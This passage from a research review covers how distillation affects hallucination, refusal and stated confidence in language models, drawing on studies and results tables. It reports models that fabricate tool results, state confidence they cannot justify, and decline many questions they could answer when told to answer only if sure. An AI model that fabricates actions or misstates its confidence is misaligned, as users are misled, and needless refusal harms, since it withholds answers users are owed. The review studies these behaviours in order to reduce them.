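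Variety seems to be the reason. A student trained on only the best of ten sampled English-to-Swahili translations, as rated by an automatic metric, did no better than one trained on a single random sample. The sampled texts also contained more of the words needed for the test. Training on ten translations beat word-level distillation in every language pair, so access to the teacher's probabilities isn't always an advantage. The word-level students were trained on those probabilities for only one translation of each sentence, and when the teacher was weak in a language, the probabilities were spread too widely to help.

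Students trained on several translations of each sentence also seemed to hallucinate less in most language pairs. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues judged this from curves of how similar each translation's embedding was to that of the correct translation, taking almost no similarity as a sign of hallucination. They didn't count hallucinations, so the size of the improvement is unclear. From English to Bambara, which the teacher translated badly, students trained on ten beam-search translations hallucinated more than those trained on one. Beam search has to return ten different texts, so it includes unlikely ones when the teacher has few good options.

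Training on several samples from the teacher can restore some of the alternatives that a single most probable text leaves out. One test checked whether translations kept the gender of a person in the English sentence. From English to Swahili, the teacher scored 52.9%, a student trained on one beam-search translation per sentence scored 49.2%, and a student trained on ten sampled translations per sentence scored 51.7%.

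The main drawback is the extra computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and the student has ten times as much text to train on in each pass. Choosing the answers carefully takes even more. For Bambara, the best method generated 256 candidates for each sentence and kept those most similar to the rest, but ordinary sampling was almost as good and much faster. The advantage of sampling over beam search also shrank as the number of source sentences grew. At a million sentences it was no longer consistent, although ten translations were still better than one.

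A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more answers per problem and more problems. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested this trade-off for mathematical reasoning, using datasets that ranged from 500 problems with 128 answers each to 16,000 problems with four each. The students' average accuracy barely changed, but the study didn't test one answer per problem or measure calibration.

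A few samples give only a rough picture of the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, five samples have a 32% chance of containing more Bs than As. An answer with a 5% probability will be missing from five samples 77% of the time and from fifty samples 8% of the time. Training on similar questions can partly make up for this, because sampling errors average out across them, but it helps little with an isolated fact such as a birthday. Extra samples also don't help if the teacher gives the same wrong birthday every time.

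## Can a student learn to sound right about things it does not know?

A teacher can also mislead a student when its answer is correct and its confidence is justified. The student learns to give similarly confident answers, but it may not acquire the knowledge that justifies the confidence.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. It lacked the fact but still produced the right kind of answer, a place.

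Suppose a teacher knows the answers to many such questions and a student knows none of them. The answers are 100 equally common places. At first the student gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 and each place 0.005, so its loss on the teacher's answer is −ln 0.005, or 5.3. If it stops saying "I don't know" and gives each place 0.01, its loss falls to 4.6. Training therefore rewards the student for answering, although it hasn't learned which place answers which question. If it samples its responses, the share that are false rises from 49.5% to 99%.

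This student is calibrated but nearly always wrong, like a model that guesses birthdays at random. A reader sees only a definite sentence like the teacher's. Soft labels wouldn't help much, because a teacher that knows the answer gives it a probability close to 1.

### Copying the teacher's manner

Concern about this problem grew in 2023, when many developers were training open models on ChatGPT's responses. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on a broad collection of these responses, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the students' accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell (figures in percent):

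| Training data from ChatGPT | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. GPT-4 rated 57% of the original LLaMA's responses as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% to 99% after training on the conversations. One student explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got everything wrong.

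Some of the lost accuracy may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match with the reference answer and a student trained on conversations may give wordier answers. There were only about 6,000 short factual questions, so they probably helped by teaching the students to state what they already knew. Gudibande and colleagues' results show that a student can pick up a teacher's confident tone without its accuracy. They also warned that imitating a better-informed model could train a student to guess, but they didn't test this.

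### Training on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues directly tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model. They asked PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

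The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned them all, they did considerable harm. This line fits the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

$k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and $u$ is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, the line predicts that learning all the unknown facts will lower accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes.

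Fine-tuning on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on questions that the model had consistently answered correctly before. When the whole training set was unknown, accuracy on these questions was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes over the data. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training data. The training answers came from a database instead of a teacher model, but SFT treats both the same way.

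Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. Later work favours a different explanation for the forgetting, which is that similar facts interfere with each other. Kaplan and colleagues found this interference in their tests with invented places. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts. That result also fits the interference explanation.

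Learning to guess is a better explanation of what models do with questions they could never answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a fine-tuned model responds to such questions with a "blind guess", the single distribution that gives the lowest total loss on its unfamiliar training examples:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

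Here $s_i$ is the training target for example $i$ and $L$ is the loss. In the Benedict example, the blind guess is 1% for each place.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers from A to D. In one version of the data, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% each for B and C. When the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were split evenly among all four letters, the probabilities moved towards 25% each. A student's guesses therefore depend on the answers it saw in training for questions it couldn't answer, and a knowledgeable teacher answers all of those questions confidently.

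### Distilled reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one called R1, partly with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text that R1 generated. These students are a widely used example of sequence-level distillation.

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether such models invent tools, meaning outside programs that a model can call. Each request needed a specific tool that the model didn't have. In one test it had no tools at all, and in another it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that the necessary tool was missing. One model instead claimed to have looked up a restaurant and gave its address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville". The table gives the percentage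 of responses that hallucinated:

| Model | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.5 | 99.7 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 96.3 | 100 |
| R1 itself | 17.6 | 42.6 |

The students hallucinated far more often than their teacher. They had apparently learned to carry out tasks confidently but not to hold back when the teacher would, although small models were also worse at holding back before distillation.

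Distilled models also seem to recall fewer facts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared R1's students with the models DeepSeek had started from. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Student | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Llama 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
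| Qwen 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |

Only the Llama 8B student got much worse on both tests. These figures also don't show whether the students gave more false answers or declined more often. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) did count false answers, and R1's students gave more of them than instruction-tuned models of the same size on three hallucination tests.

The two studies got conflicting results for models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 was more accurate than DeepSeek's ordinary model in Yao and colleagues' tests but hallucinated more in Li and Ng's. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the effect of this combined training on hallucination as an open question.

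### Does longer thinking help?

A model's hallucination rate depends on how often it answers as well as on how much it knows:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \text{share answered} \times \text{error rate among answers}$$

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 90% of those answers wrong makes 72 false statements. If it answers only 60, with the same error rate, it makes 54.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, found that longer thinking mainly changes the share of questions that models answer. They told most of their 14 models to answer only when sure, and made R1's students think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever they would have stopped. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student's hallucination rate on SimpleQA fell by more than 12 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 530 to 1,580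 tokens. Where the extra thinking removed a hallucination, the student declined to answer in 88.8% of cases and answered correctly in the other 11.2%. It still hallucinated more than some smaller open models, including R1's Llama 8B student.

But longer thinking can also make a model hallucinate more. The hallucination rate of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose by 25 points on the same test, and 95% of its new false answers were to questions it had declined when it thought less. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year, and invented details to support it.

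Thinking can't supply a fact that the model's training never gave it. Zhao and colleagues express this limit as a bound for questions with $m$ equally likely answers:

$$\Pr[\text{no right answer}] \ge 1 - \frac{I + \ln 2}{\ln m}$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information the trained model contains about the answer. For a birthday that never appeared in training, $I$ is zero and $m$ is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. The bound is loose, since random guessing fails 99.7% of the time. A search tool removes the limit. When GPT-5 mini had one, longer thinking raised its accuracy on a set of difficult research questions from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%.

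### Is distillation to blame?

The comparisons above don't isolate the effect of distillation, because R1's students differ from the other models in several ways.

One difference is that the instruction-tuned models Yin and colleagues compared with the students had already had general training as assistants, and may have learned to admit when a tool was missing. DeepSeek built the Llama 8B student on a base model without that training. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) pair the Qwen 7B student with a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, not the general model that Yin and colleagues used.

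Writing out reasoning may also increase hallucination by itself. Turning on reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which requires no retraining, raised its hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool available, and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an irrelevant one. Yin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, without a teacher, to train Qwen2.5 7B to use tools. When the model had to reason before acting, its hallucination rate with no tool available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. When it acted without reasoning, the rate rose only to 41.4%, so most of the increase came from the reasoning step.

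The training data are a third possible cause. Developers train reasoning models mainly on mathematics, logic and code, where nearly every problem has an answer, so a student trained on such data has few refusals to learn from.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that distillation passes on the style of reasoning better than the judgement behind it. They used people's response times as a measure of difficulty. The length of R1's reasoning correlated with those times at 0.64, against 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for similar undistilled models. After adjusting for accuracy, the students' reasoning was about 2.4 times as long as the undistilled models' output. But the students had learned more than a style, since their average accuracy was also higher (90.0% against 85.7%).

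A better test would train copies of one base model on the same questions. One copy would learn from the teacher's short answers, another from the teacher's full reasoning and a third from the base model's own reasoning. The researchers would then count right answers, false answers and refusals separately.

### Leaving out what the student does not know

If unfamiliar answers teach a student to guess, a developer can remove them from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with the unknown facts in their dataset. After 50 passes, the model trained on the filtered data was more accurate than one trained on all the data, and the advantage grew with the number of unknown facts removed. With early stopping, filtering made almost no difference, so stopping early may be enough when a model is learning a single task. Early stopping is harder to apply to a mixture of tasks, because accuracy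 peaks at different times for different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues also report that Meta's developers similarly chose instruction examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

Filtering the training data too strictly can lower accuracy. Training only on facts that the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, whereas training on facts that it sometimes got right gave 43.6%, apparently because this gave the model practice with facts it could not recall reliably.

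Filtering also takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to query the student repeatedly about every example. Long answers are harder to filter because they may mix facts the student has learned with facts it hasn't. Filtering removes examples that encourage guessing, but it doesn't teach the student how to respond to an unfamiliar question.

### Teaching the student to decline

Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but replaced their answers with "I don't know". Half the training set was unknown. They report the share of test questions answered and the accuracy on those, which give these results per 100 questions:

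| Target for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new targets removed about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 7 right ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. The 7 is a net figure, so the model could have wrongly declined more questions than that. The model would score lower on ordinary accuracy, which is the incentive problem that Kalai and colleagues describe.

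The refusals in the training data have to fall on questions the student itself cannot answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned one model to answer "I don't know" to trivia questions that were unfamiliar to it, and another with the same number of "I don't know" answers assigned to random questions. The first model declined more often as questions became less familiar, while the second declined about equally often whether or not it could have answered correctly.

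A teacher's refusals are therefore a poor guide to when the student should refuse. If the teacher can answer 90 of 100 questions and the student knows 60, the teacher's data contain 10 refusals and 30 confident answers that the student can't support. Copying refusals works better when the reason for them is visible in the prompt. Gudibande and colleagues' student models learned to avoid toxic output much as ChatGPT did, and the student model that Lewis and colleagues trained on mismatched manual passages never declined a question its passage could answer. In both cases the student didn't need to judge its own memory. Doing so may be especially hard for distilled reasoning models, which Yao and colleagues found had partly lost their starting models' internal signals of uncertainty.

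Reinforcement learning can match refusals to the student's knowledge automatically, because it scores the student's own answers. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed when unsure if declining also lost 3 points, but increasingly said "I don't know" if declining scored zero. The second scheme is equivalent to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a confidence threshold of 60%.

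For long texts, Kang and colleagues used a reward model, a separate model that scores each response for accuracy. They trained one version on GPT-3.5's writing and another on writing by Llama 2 7B, the model they wanted to improve, with an automatic fact-checker supplying the scores in both cases. The share of true facts in the final model's writing was:

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
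|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama 2's own text | 64% | 80% |

The reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores from GPT-3.5's text, which contained many true facts it couldn't verify. It learned to give them lower scores from Llama 2's own text, where they were more often false. The final model then wrote less detailed answers about obscure subjects, with fewer false facts and at least as many true ones.

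Later attempts to teach refusal have had mixed results. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe a method that rewards "I don't know" on unanswerable problems and preserves performance on solvable ones. Yin and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in the model they had trained to reason before using tools. They trained it on pairs of responses to prefer admitting that a tool was missing over inventing one and, to discourage needless refusals, to prefer using an available tool over declining. Its hallucination rate when no tool was available fell from 90.2% to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. They didn't report how much of that loss came from wrongly declined tasks.

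Telling a model to decline when unsure takes fewer resources but is unreliable. A similar instruction not to use missing tools lowered the same model's hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the instruction to answer only when sure made GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 decline more than 80% of questions. Without it, GPT-5 mini correctly answered 47% of one set of multi-step questions even at low reasoning effort, so many of its refusals were probably unnecessary.

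## Can a student be taught to state how sure it is?

Instead of only answering or declining, a student can answer and state its confidence, which lets the user decide how much risk to accept, provided the stated confidence is accurate. In distillation, that confidence normally comes from the teacher, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole output, including its stated confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues argue that the student should not copy the teacher's confidence, and propose replacing it with the student's own success rate.

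### Why the teacher's confidence is the wrong target

Zhang and colleagues studied on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student but only the teacher sees privileged context. Suppose the student solves a chemistry problem in three out of eight attempts, while the teacher, with the solution in its prompt, solves it nearly every time. A confidence close to 1 is then accurate for the teacher but far too high for the student. The loss covers every token, including the digits of the confidence, so training pushes the student to state the teacher's confidence.

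They support this argument with three propositions. For example, suppose the privileged context is a hint. Half the possible hints raise the model's success rate on the problem to 0.65, and the other half mislead it and lower the rate to 0.10.

1. The student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question, because that chance depends on a hint the student never sees. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average over all hints, 0.375, which is also the student's own success rate.
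2. Informative hints make the teacher's text more predictable, so its entropy is lower on average than the student's. A student that matches the teacher becomes surer of its tokens without having the information that justified it.
3. If developers supply only helpful hints, the teacher succeeds more often than the student. In the example its success rate would be 0.65, which is 0.275 too high for the student.

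The proofs are sound, but they concern how often the teacher succeeds and how predictable its text is, not the confidence it states. That confidence may be high simply because the teacher copies it from an example in its prompt. In one teacher prompt that Zhang and colleagues publish, the worked answer ends with "Confidence: 1.0".

Privileged context also reduces the doubt expressed in the reasoning. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a teacher with richer context expresses less uncertainty, and that suppressing expressions of uncertainty improves performance in chemistry but reduces it in mathematics. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that the training signal discouraged words such as "Maybe", and that trained students wrote fewer tokens that mark doubt or a change of direction.

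### Using the student's own success rate

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is calibration-aware on-policy distillation, or CaOPD. It changes the confidence target and leaves the rest of the training almost untouched:

1. The student attempts each question eight times without the privileged context.
2. A program checks the answers. If three of the eight are right, the confidence target is 0.375.
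3. The student writes an answer to train on, and the program replaces its stated confidence with 0.375. It makes the same replacement in the teacher's privileged context.
4. Student and teacher both score the revised text, and the student trains on the reverse KL as usual.

The confidence line comes after the answer, so the student still learns how to answer from the teacher. To see what the new target gains, suppose the student is right with probability $p$ and states a confidence $c$. Its expected Brier score is

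$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.375$, the score is 0.625 at full confidence and about 0.234 at a confidence of 0.375. The student can get below 0.234 only by distinguishing its right attempts from its wrong ones.

The number of attempts per question matters because the student writes its confidence as text. With one attempt, every target is 0 or 1. If the student gets three eighths of similar questions right, a classifier trained on these targets would average them to a probability of 0.375, but a language model learns to write either "1.0" or "0.0", and never "0.375". Zhang and colleagues found that students stayed overconfident with four attempts or fewer, and that more than eight added little. Eight attempts still give a rough estimate, since a student whose true success rate is 0.375 gets exactly three right only 28% of the time. The researchers also repeat the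 sampling during training, so that the targets reflect the student's improvement.

### Did the stated confidence become more accurate?

The main experiments used two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and two tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. Zhang and colleagues added CaOPD to two existing forms of self-distillation. One, SDFT, shows the teacher a worked answer from the dataset. The other, SDPO, shows it a successful attempt by the student. The table gives results before training, after ordinary SDFT and after SDFT with CaOPD:

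| Model and task | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 31.0 → 49.1 → 50.0 | 0.897 → 0.972 → 0.382 | 0.587 → 0.486 → 0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 64.7 → 67.6 → 70.6 | 0.971 → 0.996 → 0.699 | 0.324 → 0.321 → 0.228 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 33.8 → 45.2 → 44.8 | 0.831 → 0.882 → 0.529 | 0.492 → 0.429 → 0.176 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 54.4 → 67.6 → 72.1 | 0.911 → 0.981 → 0.891 | 0.367 → 0.304 → 0.177 |

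Ordinary distillation raised mean confidence in all four cases, and in all four with SDPO. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the overconfidence gap narrowed in all eight comparisons because accuracy rose by more than confidence, although they write that the gap widened. On science questions, for example, SDFT raised Qwen's confidence by 7.5 percentage points and its accuracy by 18, which reduced the gap from 58.7 points to 48.1. Distillation therefore reduced overconfidence but left most of it in place.

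CaOPD cut the ECE in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy, but it overcorrected in places. Qwen's mean confidence on science fell to 0.382, although half its answers were right. Its ECE of 0.266 is more than twice the 12-point gap between its mean confidence and its accuracy, so its confidence must have been too high on some answers and too low on others.

A useful baseline is a student that always states its average accuracy as its confidence. At 50% accuracy, this baseline has a Brier score of 0.25. Qwen trained with CaOPD and SDFT scored 0.281 on science questions, which is worse. CaOPD with SDFT did worse than the baseline in three of the four cases. CaOPD with SDPO did better in all four, for example scoring 0.134 against the baseline's 0.158 for Qwen on science.

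Confidence that is the same for every answer can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers also measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Ties count as failures, so a model that always outputs 1.0 scores zero.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 0.396 | 0.085 | 0.555 |
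| Olmo-3-7B, science | 0.488 | 0.397 | 0.568 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 0.351 | 0.503 | 0.580 |

Ordinary distillation improved the ranking in two cases and worsened it in two. The worst result, 0.085, came from a student that stated almost total confidence in nearly everything. CaOPD improved the ranking in all four cases. In one example, a user asked for the text of Proverbs 18:24, and both students chose the right tool but added settings the user had not requested. The ordinary student stated a confidence of 1.00. The CaOPD student stated 0.10, which is low enough that software could stop and ask the user.

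CaOPD needs a way to check answers. When no program can check them, Zhang and colleagues have the teacher write a reference answer using its privileged context, then count how many of the student's attempts agree with it. Comparing the attempts only with each other would make eight identical wrong answers look like certainty, a problem this method avoids. With reference answers, Qwen's ECE was 0.271 on science and 0.240 on tools, nearly as good as with a checker.

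The researchers also describe a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", under which larger models stay overconfident. Their survey of 12 large models on the same chemistry questions only partly supports it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.997, but Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model in the survey, was right 83.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.838. Their tests of Qwen3 students from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters give clearer evidence, since ordinary SDFT left every student with a mean confidence near 1. With CaOPD, confidence varied with accuracy, but not always closely. The smallest student was right about 58% of the time but stated a mean confidence of about 0.3. The researchers call this faithful, although it is severe underconfidence.

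### Compared with rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning offers another way to train stated confidence. A method called RLCR gives each response the reward

$$R = z - (c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. A confident wrong answer scores −1, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores −0.01. Zhang and colleagues compared RLCR with SDPO and with CaOPD added to SDPO. Each cell gives accuracy and ECE:

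| Model and task | RLCR | SDPO | SDPO with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 65.8%, 0.143 | 80.6%, 0.157 | 80.3%, 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 61.9%, 0.175 | 66.2%, 0.298 | 70.9%, 0.133 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | 53.4%, 0.229 | 63.0%, 0.286 | 64.0%, 0.241 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | 60.6%, 0.214 | 68.0%, 0.314 | 67.6%, 0.180 |

CaOPD's clearest advantage over RLCR is accuracy. Its ECE was about the same as RLCR's on science questions, and slightly worse for Olmo. A second calibration reward, CAR, gave lower accuracy than RLCR and a higher ECE in every case.

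Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration rewards impose a "capability tax". On science, Qwen scored 74.5% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, but 65.8% with RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of accuracy when the same model was trained on mathematics, where it averaged 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with a reward for right answers alone. The loss therefore seems to depend on the task or the training settings.

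### An untrained domain

To test whether the skill carries over, Zhang and colleagues trained students on one task and tested them on the other. After training on tools, Qwen had an ECE of 0.358 on science questions with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT alone. The CaOPD student's mean confidence fell from 0.699 on tools to 0.334 on science, where it was less accurate, so it had learned something about which task was harder. But it hadn't learned to separate right from wrong answers within the new task, where its ranking score was 0.348, against 0.353 for SDFT.

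Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Qwen trained on science with CaOPD had a mean confidence of 0.954 on tools but was 64.7% accurate, and its ECE was 0.307, hardly better than the 0.329 from SDFT. Olmo did somewhat better, with ECE and ranking improving in both directions. Zhang and colleagues' claim that CaOPD teaches a general "meta-skill" is too strong for these results.

CaOPD worked better when students trained on one task after the other. After Qwen trained on tools and then science, its ECE on science was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 without it. The exception was Olmo on tools, where CaOPD barely changed the ECE (0.285 against 0.294) and worsened the Brier score, because the student had become underconfident.

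### Separating right answers from wrong ones

CaOPD gives every answer to a question the same confidence target. In the example, the three right attempts and the five wrong ones would all get 0.375, so the student has no reason to notice signs of a mistake in a particular attempt. Wang and colleagues address this with a method called CalibSFT, which mixes the success rate $q$ with the outcome $z$ of the attempt:

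$$c^* = \lambda q + (1-\lambda)z$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the researchers' default, right attempts get a target of 0.6875 and wrong ones get 0.1875. The average is still 0.375, so a student that can't tell the attempts apart still minimizes its Brier score by stating 0.375. CalibSFT trains the student to state its confidence after both right and wrong attempts, but to imitate only the reasoning in right ones. Because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1, the researchers also selected examples so that each target value appeared equally often.

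They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, most of which ask factual questions. They measured how well its confidence ranked answers using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
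|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On unfamiliar tasks, CalibSFT alone lowered the ECE but made the ranking worse, much as CaOPD did with Qwen. CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning gave the best result on every measure. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts a confidence level only when the model states it, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. CalibSFT makes low figures common enough for reinforcement learning to adjust them.

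*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) also assigns confidence to each answer separately, but bases it on how often the model gives that answer. The method samples 100 responses per question and groups those with the same meaning. If 60 of them agree, but answers with that much agreement are right only 45% of the time on held-out questions, it lowers the confidence from 0.60 to 0.45. It then turns that number into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tunes the model on the answer with the phrase attached.

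On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama 3.2 3B's AUROC rose to 0.743, from 0.548 when the researchers simply asked for its confidence. On questions about social situations, it rose from 0.545 to 0.784. Ministral 8B's AUROC rose by about 0.1 on both. Hager and colleagues didn't report ECE, because a phrase has no exact number to compare with accuracy. They describe the drop in accuracy from simple prompting as small, but it occurred in all four comparisons and was 8 points for Llama on MMLU.

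Some of that loss may come from training on wrong answers, which the student needs as examples of low confidence but may also learn to repeat. When the researchers allowed up to three wrong answers per question in a smaller model's training data, its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757, but its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 44.7%. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) avoids this by training the model only on the confidence tokens, using its success rate over several samples as the target.

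Leaving out wrong answers can keep a model from learning when to be less sure. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, preregistered a plan to train Gemma 3 4B on its success rate over ten samples, using only trivia questions where its most common answer was right. Nearly all the targets were 95%, and the model learned to say 95% for almost everything. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points even though the training answers were correct, so wrong answers can't be the only reason such training lowers accuracy.

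In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli added the excluded questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets. But the model now almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it marked 5% and 77.1% of those it marked 95%, which works out to an ECE of about 0.18. It probably used so few values because 85% of the training questions had a success rate of zero or 100%. Trivia recall is often all or nothing, so repeated samples may give fewer intermediate targets for facts than for reasoning problems.

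A student can express its confidence in words instead of a number. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning and fine-tunes the model on sentences with a matching amount of hedging. In any format, the choice of training target matters most. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared students trained on three targets: a probe's estimate from the model's internal activations, the frequency of an answer among repeated samples, and the original model's stated confidence. Each student reproduced the pattern of its own target. After training on the original model's stated confidence, the student's figures were almost as far from the probe's estimates as they were without training.

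### Does the argument apply to a larger teacher?

In CaOPD, the teacher and student are the same model given different information. Most distillation uses a larger teacher, so the argument applies there only by analogy. A larger teacher's extra knowledge could have the same effect as the privileged context, because it can justify more confidence than the student should have. The student's own success rate would be a suitable target here too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with a larger teacher.

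*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of models that carry out multi-step tasks, makes a similar argument. It adds that small imitation errors accumulate over a long task, so the student reaches situations the teacher would not have reached. On-policy distillation might help because it trains the student on the situations the student itself reaches, but the survey found no study testing whether this narrows the calibration gap.

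Two studies with larger teachers measured confidence without asking the student to state it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) used on-policy training to distill a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model into a 7-billion-parameter student, and computed confidence from how concentrated the student's token probabilities were. Distillation slightly improved how well confidence measured before the student began reasoning predicted which mathematics problems it would solve (AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.644). Later in the reasoning, wrong solutions could have higher confidence than right ones. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of solutions was 53.5% accurate, compared with 58.5% for a vote among all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text had the same weakness, so the problem wasn't specific to on-policy training.

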